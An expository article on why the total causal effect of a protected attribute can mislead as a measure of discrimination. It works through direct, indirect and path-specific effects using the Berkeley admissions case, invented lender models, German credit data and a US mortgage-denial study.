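# Why the total causal effect of a protected attribute can mislead as a measure of algorithmic discrimination

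## What the total causal effect measures and how it divides into channels

The total causal effect of a protected attribute on a decision is the average change in that decision if everyone's race, sex, religion or other legally protected characteristic took one value rather than another. It combines the effects along every route by which the attribute can influence the decision. Some routes are discriminatory and others may be justified, and effects along different routes can cancel. The total effect can therefore be large when many people would say nobody suffered discrimination, or zero when somebody did.

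Researchers apply the measure to lending, hiring, university admissions and criminal justice, where software now makes or guides many decisions. They calculate it the same way whether a person or a program decides.

### A graph with four kinds of variable

A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first may influence the second. The word "may" matters. An arrow leaves the possibility open, while a missing arrow rules it out, so the strong assumptions in a graph lie in the arrows that its author left out. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, use one small template for many different settings. It has four kinds of variable:

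- X, the protected attribute, for example sex.
- W, the mediators. X influences them and they in turn influence the decision, as education might.
- Z, the confounders. They affect the decision and are associated with X, but X does not cause them. Age is a common example.
- Y, the decision.

Arrows run from X directly to Y, from X through W to Y, and from Z to both W and Y. Z is also linked to X because the two tend to vary together.

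Confounders can make a correlation misleading. In *A Review of the Role of Causality in Developing Trustworthy AI Systems*, Ganguly, Fazlija and colleagues (2023) repeat the well-known example that countries eating more chocolate win more Nobel prizes per head. Prosperity plausibly raises both, and the chocolate does not cause the prizes.

An intervention on a variable, written do(x), fixes its value from outside and removes every arrow that points into it. The rest of the graph can then change as a result. If an analyst sets sex to "female" for everyone in the model, education and the decision can change because arrows lead to them from sex, while age stays the same. People disagree about what it would mean to set a real person's race, but the calculation only requires changing the model.

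### From the raw gap to the total effect

The simplest measure of disparity is the raw gap, the difference in outcome rates between two groups:

P(y | x1) − P(y | x0)

Here y is the outcome at issue, x0 is the reference group and x1 is the group whose treatment is in question. The vertical bar means "among people who have". Papers also call this quantity total variation, risk difference or the demographic parity gap. Anyone with a list of past decisions can compute it. The total causal effect replaces observing the attribute with setting it:

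P(y | do(x1)) − P(y | do(x0))

*Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) shows how much the two can differ, using a hypothetical program that decides which teachers to fire. The attribute of interest is whether a teacher's class started the year with low or high scores. No law protects this attribute, but the calculation would be the same for race. The neighbourhood's income is a confounder because it influences both the class's scores and the firing decision. Half of the schools are in low-income areas and half are in high-income ones.

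| Neighbourhood | Share of classes that start low | Firing rate, low-scoring class | Firing rate, high-scoring class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income | 80% | 1% | 2% |
| High-income | 20% | 25% | 6.75% |

Among teachers with low-scoring classes, four in five work in low-income areas, so their overall firing rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 25% = 5.8%. The rate for teachers with high-scoring classes is 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 6.75%, which is also 5.8%, so the raw gap is zero. But in high-income areas, a teacher who happens to get a low-scoring class has a 25% chance of being fired, compared with under 7% for a colleague with a high-scoring class. This difference doesn't show up in the overall rates because most low-scoring classes are in areas where the program fires hardly anyone.

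If we gave every teacher a low-scoring class, half would still be in each kind of area, and the program would fire 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 25% = 13% of them. If we gave every teacher a high-scoring class, it would fire about 4.4%. The total effect of a low-scoring class is the difference, about 8.6 percentage points. This is an average across the two kinds of area. A low-scoring class raises the risk of being fired by about 18 points in high-income areas and lowers it by one point in low-income areas.

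The raw gap can also err in the other direction. Zhang and Bareinboim (2017), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, describe an invented company that hires purely on education, in a society where more educated people are less religious. The raw gap between believers and non-believers is 1, the largest possible. The total effect of religion is zero, because changing an applicant's religion would not change her education or, therefore, her job offer.

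The two formulas differ only in how they weight the confounder:

P(y | x) = sum over z of P(y | x, z) × P(z | x)

P(y | do(x)) = sum over z of P(y | x, z) × P(z)

The raw rate weights each value of Z by how common it is within the group, while the interventional rate weights it by how common it is in the whole population. If the attribute and the confounder vary independently, the two sets of weights are equal and the raw gap is the total effect. The raw gap also equals the total effect when the graph has no confounder, however many mediators it has. Claims about the total effect then apply to the raw gap as well, which is easier to measure.

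Where confounders do exist, the difference between the raw gap and the total effect is the spurious part:

raw gap = total effect + spurious part

For the teachers, the spurious part is about −8.6 points, which exactly cancels the total effect of +8.6 in the raw gap. The total effect excludes the spurious part, but it does not separate the remaining routes, which are the subject of most arguments about discrimination.

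### Direct and indirect effects

In an invented example of a warehouse firm, men are the reference group x0, women are x1, a forklift licence is the only mediator, and there are no confounders.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a licence | 80% | 40% |
| Hiring rate with a licence | 60% | 40% |
| Hiring rate without a licence | 10% | 10% |

The firm hires 50% of the men (0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10%) and 22% of the women, so the total effect of being a woman is −28 percentage points. This total combines any effect of the way the firm treats women with any effect of the licences.

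One approach is to fix the mediator at the same value for everyone. The result, called a controlled direct effect, depends on the value the analyst chooses. Women lose 20 points among people with licences and nothing among people without. Indirect effects are harder to isolate. Fixing the licence blocks the path through it, but there is no variable to fix that would block the direct arrow from X to Y. Indirect effects had no accepted definition outside linear models until early this century.

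Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper that dates from 2001, supplied one. The idea is to let the decision-maker respond to one value of the attribute while the mediators respond to the other. Write Y(a, W(b)) for the rate of favourable decisions when the decision-maker treats people as having value a and the mediators take the values they would have had under b. Then:

direct effect, x0 to x1 = Y(x1, W(x0)) − Y(x0, W(x0))

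indirect effect, x0 to x1 = Y(x0, W(x1)) − Y(x0, W(x0))

Pearl calls the first quantity the natural direct effect because each person's mediator keeps the value it would naturally have had. The direct effect is the change in men's hiring if the employer treated men's applications as though they came from women. The indirect effect is the change in men's hiring if men had women's qualifications but the employer still treated them as men.

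If the warehouse treated men as it treats women but their licences stayed the same, it would hire 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10% = 34% of them. The direct effect is therefore 34 − 50 = −16 percentage points. If men instead held licences at the women's rate but were still treated as men, it would hire 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10% = 30% of them, so the indirect effect is 30 − 50 = −20 percentage points.

These do not add up to −28. They add up to −36. The reason is that a licence is worth 50 points to a man and only 30 to a woman, so the loss from lacking one looks bigger at men's rates than at women's. To get an exact split, the analyst has to measure the licences at women's rates, by starting from women and giving them men's licences. That is the indirect effect of the reverse change:

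indirect effect, x1 to x0 = Y(x1, W(x0)) − Y(x1, W(x1))

For the warehouse it is 34 − 22 = +12 points. Now subtract it from the direct effect. The term Y(x1, W(x0)) appears in both and drops out, which leaves Y(x1, W(x1)) − Y(x0, W(x0)), and that is the total effect:

total effect = direct effect (x0 to x1) − indirect effect (x1 to x0)

The numbers agree, since −16 − 12 = −28. The formula goes from men to women in two steps, first from men to a hybrid and then from the hybrid to women.

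The formula becomes a plain sum when reversing the change flips the sign of the indirect effect but not its size. This happens in linear models, where a licence changes everybody's hiring rate by the same amount. Suppose that being a woman directly changes the hiring rate by a and the licence rate by b, and that having a licence changes the hiring rate by c. Then the total effect is a + b × c. Researchers multiply the effects along each route and add the products.

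Splitting the total this way is now common in fairness research, as *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) notes, and *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) uses the same two formulas. But nobody ever observes the hybrid, because no applicant is a woman to the employer and a man to the licensing office. Even a perfect randomised experiment does not in general reveal these rates, so analysts have to infer them by assuming a causal graph that rules out certain hidden confounders. The choice of graph can change the sign of the estimated effect. In a heart-failure dataset, *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (2026) found an indirect effect of −4.48% under one graph and +5.03% under another.

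### Explaining variables and proxies

Direct and indirect effects are too coarse for many disputes, because one indirect route may be acceptable and another not. A path-specific effect is the effect along a chosen set of routes. The analyst sets the attribute to x1 along those routes, keeps it at x0 along all the others, and compares the resulting rate with the rate when it is x0 everywhere. The direct effect is the special case where the only chosen route is the direct arrow.

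Makhlouf and colleagues illustrate this with an invented employer and twelve applicants. Sex influences hiring directly, through education, and through hobbies (mechanical or not). The employer would hire nine of the twelve if all were men and seven if all were women, a total effect of −2/12. The survey treats education as a fair ground for hiring and hobbies as a stand-in for sex, so the path-specific effect includes only the direct path and the path through hobbies. If sex were set to female along those two paths and education stayed as it would be for men, the employer would hire eight. The path-specific effect is −1/12, and the second job is lost only when education changes too.

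Education here is an explaining variable, a mediator that people accept as a justified basis for the decision. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea as a "resolving variable". The hobby is a proxy variable, a mediator that people do not accept as a justified basis because it stands in for the protected attribute. Some authors call it a redlining variable, after lenders' practice of refusing customers by district and so, in effect, often by race. The distinction also applies in educational testing, where *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research* (2026) treats ability as a resolving mediator. If two groups differ on an exam question because they differ in the ability it tests, the difference is permissible, whereas a direct effect of group on the answer is unfair.

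People can't tell from the data alone whether a variable that the attribute influences is explaining or proxy, so they have to decide how to label it. Kilbertus and colleagues also show that the conclusion depends on what an analyst assumes about unlabelled variables. On what they call the sceptical view, every route from the attribute to the decision is suspect unless it passes through an explaining variable. On the benevolent view, every route is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy. Suppose a hiring program uses gaps in applicants' employment history, and nobody has settled whether that is legitimate. The sceptical analyst would count the resulting disparity as discrimination and the benevolent one would not, even though both have the same graph and data.

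A path-specific effect may also be impossible to compute from data, even when the analyst has measured every confounder, if a variable on a chosen route also affects the decision through a route outside the chosen set. In a graph without hidden confounders, an analyst can always compute the total effect.

### How the channels line up with the law

US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is treating a person differently because of a protected attribute, from disparate impact, which is a neutral rule that harms one group more without sufficient justification. European law draws a similar line between direct and indirect discrimination. Plečko and Bareinboim match disparate treatment with the direct effect. Pearl does much the same, citing a 1996 appeals court test of whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of another race "and everything else had been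 the same". Disparate impact covers the indirect and spurious channels, except for what the business can justify. Proxy variables mostly fall under disparate impact, and *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) reports the view of the legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz that proxy discrimination is a subset of it. The match between legal categories and causal effects is rough, since an employer who adopts a neutral-looking rule to keep women out commits disparate treatment, though the graph may show only an indirect path. Makhlouf and colleagues sort the measures differently, with the total effect under disparate impact and path-specific effects under disparate treatment.

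### Two ways for the total to mislead

A decision-maker can produce a total effect without discriminating. In the linear shorthand, this happens when a is zero, b × c is large, and the mediator is an explaining variable. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that the total effect can be nonzero even when there is no direct effect, or when there is no indirect effect. An auditor who finds a total effect of 20 points therefore knows that the attribute affects the outcome through at least one channel, but does not yet know whether the decision-maker did anything wrong.

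A decision-maker can also discriminate without producing a total effect, if a and b × c have opposite signs and similar sizes. Suppose a firm's interviewers mark women down by ten points, while its preference for a qualification that more women hold raises their hiring rate by ten. The total effect is zero, but a woman at interview still loses ten points that a man with the same qualification would keep.

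## Graduate admissions at Berkeley: a large total effect without a direct one

The best-known case of a large total effect without a direct effect is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. For autumn 1973, the university admitted 44.2% of the 8,442 men and 34.6% of the 4,321 women who applied, according to *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025). With so many applicants, a gap of nearly ten percentage points is very unlikely to be due to chance.

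Departments at Berkeley made their own admissions decisions, so Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and William O'Connell compared 85 of them in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (1975) to find which were responsible for the overall gap. Four admitted women at a significantly lower rate than men, and six admitted men at a significantly lower rate than women. When they pooled the departments, allowing for how hard each one was to get into, they found a small bias in women's favour. The overall gap arose because women applied in larger proportions to departments that rejected most applicants. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in the combined data disappears or reverses within the groups that make it up.

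### The six largest departments

The six largest departments drew a little over a third of all applicants. The figures below come from the University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, a teaching page adapted from a textbook by David Freedman, Robert Pisani and Roger Purves.

| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Men applying | Women applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
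| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| All six | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

More than half of the men applied to departments A or B, which admitted over 60% of their applicants, but only 133 of the 1,835 women did. The rest of the women applied to C, D, E and F, none of which admitted more than 37% of either sex.

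This table also shows why the literature quotes two different gaps. Over all applicants the gap is 9.6 points. Plečko and Bareinboim use 14. They don't name the subset, but the figure fits the six departments, where the rates before rounding are 44.5% for men and 30.4% for women, a difference of 14.1 points. The gap is wider there because so many of the men's applications went to two large departments that were easy to get into. Plečko and Bareinboim mistakenly describe men as "14% more likely" to get in. The difference is 14 percentage points, which made men nearly 50% more likely than women to be admitted.

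The direct effect is simple to calculate if department choice is the only mediator and nothing unmeasured influences both that choice and the admission decision. If women had applied to the same departments but been admitted at each department's rate for men, the six departments would have admitted about 556 of them. They actually admitted 557.

The calculation can also use men's applications as the weights. If every man had applied to the same department but faced the women's admission rate there, the six departments would have admitted about 51% of men instead of 45%, mostly because department A admitted women at a much higher rate than men. A companion University of Pennsylvania page weights each department by its total number of applicants and gets 39% for men and 43% for women. The direct effect of being a woman is therefore about zero with women's applications as the weights, four points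 with everyone's and seven points with men's, and none of these estimates is evidence that the committees discriminated against women.

These figures are averages, though, and Bhadane and colleagues point out that a department that favours men and another that favours women can cancel out in the direct effect. Here, the near-zero figure combines a gain of about 22 places for women in department A with losses of about 18 in C and 16 in E. The gaps in C and E are small enough that they could be due to chance, but four of the 85 departments admitted significantly fewer women, and a campus-wide average would hide them.

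### Two models with the same 14 points

Plečko and Bareinboim turn the case into an imaginary lawsuit. Rejected women sue a university over a 14-point gap, and the court has to work out how the university produced it. In both of the models on offer, half of the applicants are men, and 70% of men but only 50% of women apply to science departments. Everyone else applies to arts and humanities. The models differ only in the rule for admission:

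- Department model: the chance of admission is 0.1 + 0.7 × D, where D is 1 for science and 0 for arts.
- Sex model: the chance of admission is 0.1 + 0.14 × X, where X is 1 for men and 0 for women.

In the story, the department model is the true one. The plaintiffs' data scientists, whom Plečko and Bareinboim call "evil", built the sex model.

In the department model, science admits 80% of its applicants and arts admits 10%, regardless of sex. The university therefore admits 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 10% = 59% of the men and 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 10% = 45% of the women. In the sex model, it admits 24% of the men and 10% of the women, regardless of department.

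| | Department model | Sex model |
|---|---|---|
| Men admitted | 59% | 24% |
| Women admitted | 45% | 10% |
| Science: men / women | 80% / 80% | 24% / 10% |
| Arts: men / women | 10% / 10% | 24% / 10% |
| Direct effect of being a man | 0 | 14 points |
| Indirect effect, through department | 14 points | 0 |
| Total effect | 14 points | 14 points |

Neither model has a confounder, so the raw gap equals the total effect. Both models are linear, so the direct and indirect effects add up to 0 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 in the department model and 0.14 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.14 in the sex model.

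The models' overall admission rates differ only because of the constants chosen. If the sex model started from 0.45 instead of 0.1, it would admit 59% of men and 45% of women, as the department model does, and a table of sex against admission would look the same for both. Department records would distinguish them, because in the department model men and women who apply to the same kind of department have the same chance of admission, and in the sex model they never do. A court could therefore quickly reject the sex model if it had those records, but not if it had only the total effect, however many applicants the data covered.

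### Why the total effect is not "admissible"

Plečko and Bareinboim state the general result as a lemma, beginning with two yes-or-no criteria. The direct criterion holds if the admission rule takes sex as an input. The indirect criterion holds if sex influences something else that the rule takes as an input, such as department. Nobody outside the university can observe whether either criterion holds, so an analyst has to infer this from a number.

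A measure is admissible for a criterion if it is always zero when the criterion does not hold. A nonzero value therefore shows that the criterion holds, but a zero value does not rule it out.

The total effect is admissible for neither criterion, and the two models prove this lemma by giving a counterexample for each. The department model has no direct route and the sex model has no indirect route, yet the total effect is 14 points in both. The raw gap is also inadmissible for both criteria and for the spurious channel.

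The natural direct effect must be zero when there is no direct discrimination. If the admission rule ignores sex, then switching the sex that the committee sees, while everyone stays in the same department, changes nobody's result. For a similar reason, the natural indirect effect must be zero when there is no indirect discrimination.

The lemma matters only to someone who objects to one route more than to the other. An auditor who thought both were unjust could use the total effect without worrying about the lemma.

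### Could the committees have discriminated anyway?

Bickel and his co-authors found "no pattern of discrimination on the part of the admissions committee". In an exchange with Bickel, the statistician William Kruskal objected that comparing men and women within departments gives wrong answers if some unrecorded factor, such as the applicant's state of residence, influences both which department people apply to and whether they get in.

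Qualifications are a more obvious candidate. In the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht note that the data contain no measure of them, and that women who applied to engineering in 1973 may have been better qualified than the men who applied. Suppose an engineering department's reputation deters all but the strongest women, while half of the men who apply are strong and half are average. The committee admits 80% of strong men, 40% of average men and 60% of strong women. The department looks fair because it admits 60% of each sex overall, but each woman's chance of admission is 20 percentage points lower than that of an equally strong man.

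Bhadane and colleagues tested whether a model with hidden factors of this kind but no direct effect could have produced the data. For each department, they compared the share of all male applicants who applied there and got in with the corresponding share of women, and kept the larger. They did the same for people who applied there and were rejected, then added the two numbers. A sum above 100% for any department would mean that sex affected the decision directly. The researchers drew a million sets of admission rates consistent with the data for the six largest departments, and none gave a sum above 100%. They concluded that the fairness of the admissions is "undecidable".

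The verdict of "undecidable" is weaker than it sounds, because none of these departments could have failed the test. Department C drew 12% of the male applicants and 32% of the female ones. Had it admitted every man and refused every woman, its sum would have been 44%, the highest any department could have reached. A model without a direct effect can account for such treatment only if every applicant would have chosen a different department had they been of the other sex, and their chances there would have been the opposite. Nobody would believe this, but the test allows it. The verdict therefore reflects how permissive the test is and does not mean that the evidence was finely balanced. The within-department figures are still evidence in the committees' favour, unless the women who applied were considerably stronger than the men. Records of grades or test scores could have helped to settle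 that.

### Is department choice a good enough explanation?

Even if every committee was even-handed, the conclusion that there was no discrimination holds only if department choice is an explaining variable and not a proxy for sex. Many researchers simply assume that it is. Chiappa and Isaac (2018), whose diagram of the case appears in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022), label the direct path from sex to admission unfair and the path through department fair. In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell use a measure called conditional demographic parity, which compares the groups' shares among accepted and rejected people after sorting everyone by some relevant factor. Women made up 32% of those admitted by the six departments and 46% of those rejected. This disparity disappears after sorting by department,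 but that is evidence against discrimination only if department is a legitimate factor to sort by.

Plečko and Bareinboim introduce their department model by writing that it doesn't suggest any type of gender discrimination, but a few pages later they classify it as a case of indirect discrimination. The classification follows from their indirect criterion, which is met whenever an indirect route exists, whether or not anyone can justify it. In their earlier statement, they assume the route is justified.

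Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell blamed earlier stages of education, writing that women were "shunted by their socialization and education" toward graduate fields that were more crowded and less well funded, with lower completion rates and often poorer job prospects. They cleared the admissions committees without calling the outcome fair. In *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) argue that applicants have some say over where they apply but don't choose the gender norms they grow up with or the number of role models they see, and that an outcome that depends on these can still be unfair. On that view, the total effect measured the problem correctly, and a direct effect of about zero is misleading because it leaves out discrimination passed on by an earlier decision.

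A university arguably can't answer for an applicant's childhood, but it may have done some of the steering itself. Hardt and Recht suggest that the easier departments may have been unwelcoming to women, treated them badly in ways that applicants knew about, or advertised in ways that put them off. The admissions data can't test these conjectures. The UC Berkeley Academic Senate's *Report of the Committee on Senate Policy* offers a little evidence about the general climate. It quotes a statement from May 1969 on the "differential treatment of women" in academic life, at a time when only 15 women at Berkeley were full professors. This concerns staff and predates the admissions by four years, but a woman choosing a department could see who taught there.

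The university also decides how many places each department has. In the department model, the 14-point gap is the 20-point difference between men and women in the rate of applying to science, multiplied by the 70-point difference in admission rates between science and arts. School and family may account for the 20 points before anyone applies, but the 70 points depend on how the university caps and funds its departments. Suppose it moved places from science to arts, keeping the total the same, until science admitted 66% of applicants and arts 31%. The gap between men and women would fall to 7 points, even though applicants made the same choices and committees still ignored sex.

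A university might have good reasons for funding science more generously, such as the jobs available to graduates. It would have to defend those reasons, since an applicant's choice of department doesn't explain why that department has so few places. The Berkeley figures don't show how the university set its departments' capacity. They also cover only people who applied, among whom men outnumbered women by nearly two to one, so the 14-point gap leaves out whatever kept women from applying.

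## Bank loans: three lenders with the same total effect

The Berkeley dispute was about a single indirect route, through the choice of department. Lending usually involves several, and some are easier to defend than others. In *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, Zhang, Wu and Wu (2017) use a small graph in which race can influence a loan decision directly, or indirectly through the applicant's postcode or income. They treat income as an explaining variable, because a bank can reasonably refuse someone who earns too little to repay, and postcode as a proxy, because redlining is based on it.

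Suppose that 70% of the advantaged group have a high income and 80% live in a favourable postcode, while in the other group the figures are 40% and 50%. Three invented lenders each use one fact about the applicant to set the chance of approval:

- Lender A: 0.2 + 0.5 × income, where income is 1 if high and 0 if low.
- Lender B: 0.2 + 0.5 × postcode, where postcode is 1 if favourable and 0 if not.
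- Lender C: 0.4 + 0.15 × race, where race is 1 for the advantaged group and 0 for the other.

| | Lender A | Lender B | Lender C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate, advantaged group | 55% | 60% | 55% |
| Approval rate, other group | 40% | 45% | 40% |
| Total effect of race | 15 points | 15 points | 15 points |

A high-income applicant from the disadvantaged group has a 70% chance of getting a loan at Lender A, the same as anyone else with that income. Lender B ignores her income and race and judges her by her address. Lender C ignores her income, but her race lowers her chance by 15 percentage points. To close the gap, Lender B could stop using postcodes and Lender C could stop using race, but Lender A would have to give less weight to whether people can afford the loan.

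### Switching race along one route at a time

Zhang and colleagues measure discrimination with path-specific effects. For the loan graph, the procedure has five steps:

1. Sort the routes. The direct route forms one set, and every route that passes through a proxy forms another. A route that passes only through an explaining variable belongs to neither.
2. Take the disadvantaged group's actual approval rate as the starting point.
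3. For the direct effect, have the lender treat these applicants as members of the advantaged group while they keep their own incomes and postcodes.
4. For the proxy effect, go back to the starting point and give them the advantaged group's postcodes, changing nothing else.
5. Subtract the starting rate from each result and compare the difference with a threshold.

Write r+ for the advantaged race, r− for the other, z for postcode and m for income. Then:

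direct effect = [sum over z and m of P(loan | r+, z, m) × P(z | r−) × P(m | r−)] − P(loan | r−)

proxy effect = [sum over z and m of P(loan | r−, z, m) × P(z | r+) × P(m | r−)] − P(loan | r−)

The formulas differ only in where r+ appears. Lender B's starting approval rate is 45%. Treating the applicants as members of the advantaged group does not change this rate, so the direct effect is zero. Giving them the advantaged group's postcodes raises it to 0.2 + 0.5 × 80% = 60%, so the proxy effect is 15 points. Lender C has a direct effect of 15 points and a proxy effect of zero. Both effects are zero at Lender A because its whole gap arises through income.

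These formulas assume that income does not affect where people live. If it does, as seems likely, income lies on both an accepted route and a suspect one, and we can no longer determine the proxy effect from the data.

Zhang and colleagues count an effect as discrimination if it exceeds a threshold that depends on the law. Their example is 5 percentage points, which they attribute to the British sex discrimination legislation of 1975. But the *Sex Discrimination Act 1975* defines indirect discrimination by whether the proportion of women who can comply with a requirement is "considerably smaller" than the proportion of men, and gives no number. Romei and Ruggieri (2013) report in *A multidisciplinary survey on discrimination analysis* that the European Court of Justice has set no strict threshold, while US employment guidelines treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the other group's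 as initial evidence of adverse impact. All three lenders would fail the four-fifths test, with ratios of 73%, 75% and 73%.

A fixed number of points also treats different situations alike. Five points is a small difference if a bank approves 95% of one group and 90% of the other, but if the rates are 10% and 5%, the second group is half as likely to be approved. The threshold is a poor test of the direct effect. Lender C could pass by cutting its racial bonus from 15 points to 5, although the 1975 Act defines direct discrimination as treating a woman less favourably on the ground of her sex and sets no minimum size. Lender B could keep a third of its 50-point postcode bonus, almost 17 points, because with a 30-point difference in postcodes between the groups, that bonus produces a gap of only 5 points.

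### Why the separate effects need not add up

The direct and proxy effects leave out the income route by design, so at Lender A they add up to zero while the total effect is 15. They can also add up to less than the total when no explaining variable is involved.

A fourth lender approves 70% of advantaged applicants with good postcodes and 20% of everyone else. Overall, it approves 60% of the advantaged group and 20% of the disadvantaged group, so the total effect is 40 points. If it treated disadvantaged applicants as advantaged, the half of them with good postcodes would be approved at 70% instead of 20%, so the direct effect is 25 points. If they moved to better postcodes but the lender still saw their race, their approval rate would stay at 20%, so the proxy effect is zero. The remaining 15 points appear only when race and postcode change together.

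As with the warehouse, the direct and proxy effects add up to the total effect if the analyst measures one of them from the other side. *On Discrimination Discovery and Removal in Ranked Data using Causal Graph* (Wu, Zhang and Wu, 2018) also proves this for rankings. Advantaged applicants would lose 40 points if the lender treated them as disadvantaged, which equals the total effect and leaves zero for the proxy route. So the direct effect is 25 points measured from one side and 40 from the other, and both figures are correct.

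This matters when an audit uses a threshold. If the fourth lender cut its bonus to 9 points, the total effect would be 7.2 points, the direct effect 4.5 and the proxy effect zero. The lender would pass the 5-point tests for direct and proxy effects, although its whole gap comes from a bonus reserved for one race. An auditor can catch this by switching both routes together as well as separately.

### What to assume about a route nobody has judged

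Steps 1 to 5 need somebody to label income and postcode first. When labels are missing, an analyst can fall back on the sceptical default of Kilbertus and colleagues, under which only an explaining variable excuses a route, or on their benevolent one, under which only a proxy condemns it. Applied to the three lenders, the two defaults agree only when the labelling is complete:

| Labels that everyone accepts | Sceptic objects to | Benevolent analyst objects to |
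|---|---|---|
| None | A, B and C | None |
| Income explains | B and C | None |
| Income explains, postcode is a proxy | B and C | B |
| As above, and the race recorded on the form is a proxy | B and C | B and C |

Read literally, the benevolent default gives a surprising result: Lender C passes even though it adds 15 points for race, because the direct route runs through no proxy. The last row fixes this with a distinction that Kilbertus and colleagues draw between race itself and the things a program can observe, such as a name, a face or the language someone speaks at home. A box for race on an application form is also observable, and once an analyst labels it a proxy, Lender C fails under both defaults.

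Kilbertus and colleagues also propose a test that does not require imagining a change in a person's race. The analyst sets the proxy to the same value for everyone, repeats this for each possible value, and checks whether the decisions change. Lender B would approve 70% of applicants if everyone had a favourable postcode and 20% if everyone had an unfavourable one, so it fails the test. The 50-point difference measures the weight the lender puts on postcodes. The harm to the disadvantaged group is only 15 points, because the share of people living in favourable areas is 30 percentage points higher in the advantaged group. The test is therefore useful for identifying which practice to stop, and the path-specific effect for measuring that practice's racial consequences.

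Neither default is obviously right for lending. A modern credit model may use hundreds of variables, and a sceptic would require a justification for each one that race might influence, which is nearly all of them. The benevolent default is easier to apply but allows any proxy that nobody has identified.

### Results on German credit data

Researchers often try these methods on the German Credit dataset, which classifies 1,000 loan applicants as good or bad risks. Wu and colleagues used it to test whether causal methods work on rankings. They took age as the protected attribute and housing as the proxy, and converted each applicant's rank into a score. They built two of their three rankings so that they knew the right answer. One used a score that summed the applicant's attributes, including age. The other left age out of the sum, so any effect of age had to be indirect. The third ranked applicants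 by the amount of credit.

| Ranking | Direct effect of age | Effect through housing |
|---|---|---|
| Age included | 23.1% | 5.5% |
| Age left out | 2.6% | 6.1% |
| By credit amount | 0.5% | 1.3% |

The percentages are shares of the favoured group's average score. With a 5% threshold, the method gave the right verdict on both rankings with a known answer. Statistical measures that compare the two groups' places in the ranking flagged both but could not identify which route was responsible. Age had no direct effect on the second ranking, but the method estimated one of 2.6%, about half the threshold. The two housing effects exceed the threshold by only about a point, so a slightly higher threshold would have reversed both verdicts. None of the three rankings records a bank's decisions, so the experiment tests the method but provides no evidence about German lenders.

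Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, used the same data with sex as the protected attribute and age as a confounder. They counted the direct effect of sex as unfair, along with its effect through checking account, savings and housing, but accepted its effect through the amount and length of the loan. They corrected the suspect variables rather than dropping them, which would have thrown away useful information. Their model estimates the part of each person's finances that sex does not account for, reconstructs what the finances would have been at a baseline sex, and predicts from those. On 300 applicants held back for testing, the predictions were 76% accurate with or without the correction.

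Fairness may have required no sacrifice here because there was little to correct. Chiappa and Gillam found no significant difference between men and women in the estimated hidden part of their finances. The outcome is also a classification of credit risk, so an effect of sex on it is hard to blame on a loan officer.

The choice of unfair routes is easier to dispute than the accuracy. Wu and colleagues and Chiappa and Gillam agree that housing is suspect, but a lender would say savings are among the best evidence that someone can keep up repayments. *VACA* (2021) and *Causal normalizing flows* (2023) reused Chiappa and Gillam's graph but not their division into fair and unfair routes. Both used counterfactual fairness, which requires that a prediction would have been the same had the applicant's sex been different, whatever the route. An effect of sex through the loan amount is therefore fair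 in Chiappa and Gillam's paper but counts against a classifier in the other two.

### Mortgage denials in the United States

In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024) analysed real lending decisions on nearly nine million American mortgage applications from 2018 and 2019, using confidential federal records that include credit scores. Lenders denied 18% of Black applicants and 8% of White applicants.

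Bhutta and colleagues kept only applications that had gone through a government-backed mortgage programme's software, which recommends for or against approval. The software may not use race, ethnicity or neighbourhood. In the loan graph, this means regulators have labelled postcode a proxy and removed both the direct arrow and the postcode arrow. If lenders had followed the recommendations, the gap between Black and White applicants would still have been about nine points. The software therefore resembles Lender A, except that it uses credit history, debts and savings as well as income.

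Lenders can overrule the software, so Bhutta and colleagues compared the denial rates of increasingly similar applicants:

| What the comparison holds equal | Black–White gap in denials |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 points |
| The software's recommendation | 4.3 points |
| Also credit score, debt relative to income, loan relative to property value, income, county, lender and other details | 2 points |

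The gap for Hispanic applicants fell from 3.1 points to 1 after adjustment. A study of lending in the early 1990s by Alicia Munnell and colleagues found a gap of about eight points after similar adjustments, so lenders seem to treat applicants much more evenly now than they did then.

Even the last two points may not all be a direct effect of race. Bhutta and colleagues found that the software recommended denial 1.5 points more often for Black applicants than for White applicants who looked the same in the research data. Since the software isn't given applicants' race, it must have been responding to something missing from those data, such as cash reserves. They also found that, among large lenders, those strictest with White applicants had the largest unexplained racial gaps and the most lenient had almost none. This fits with strict lenders reacting to risks that the researchers couldn't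 see. The *Journal of Finance* version (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2025) keeps this conclusion and an unexplained gap of one to two points.

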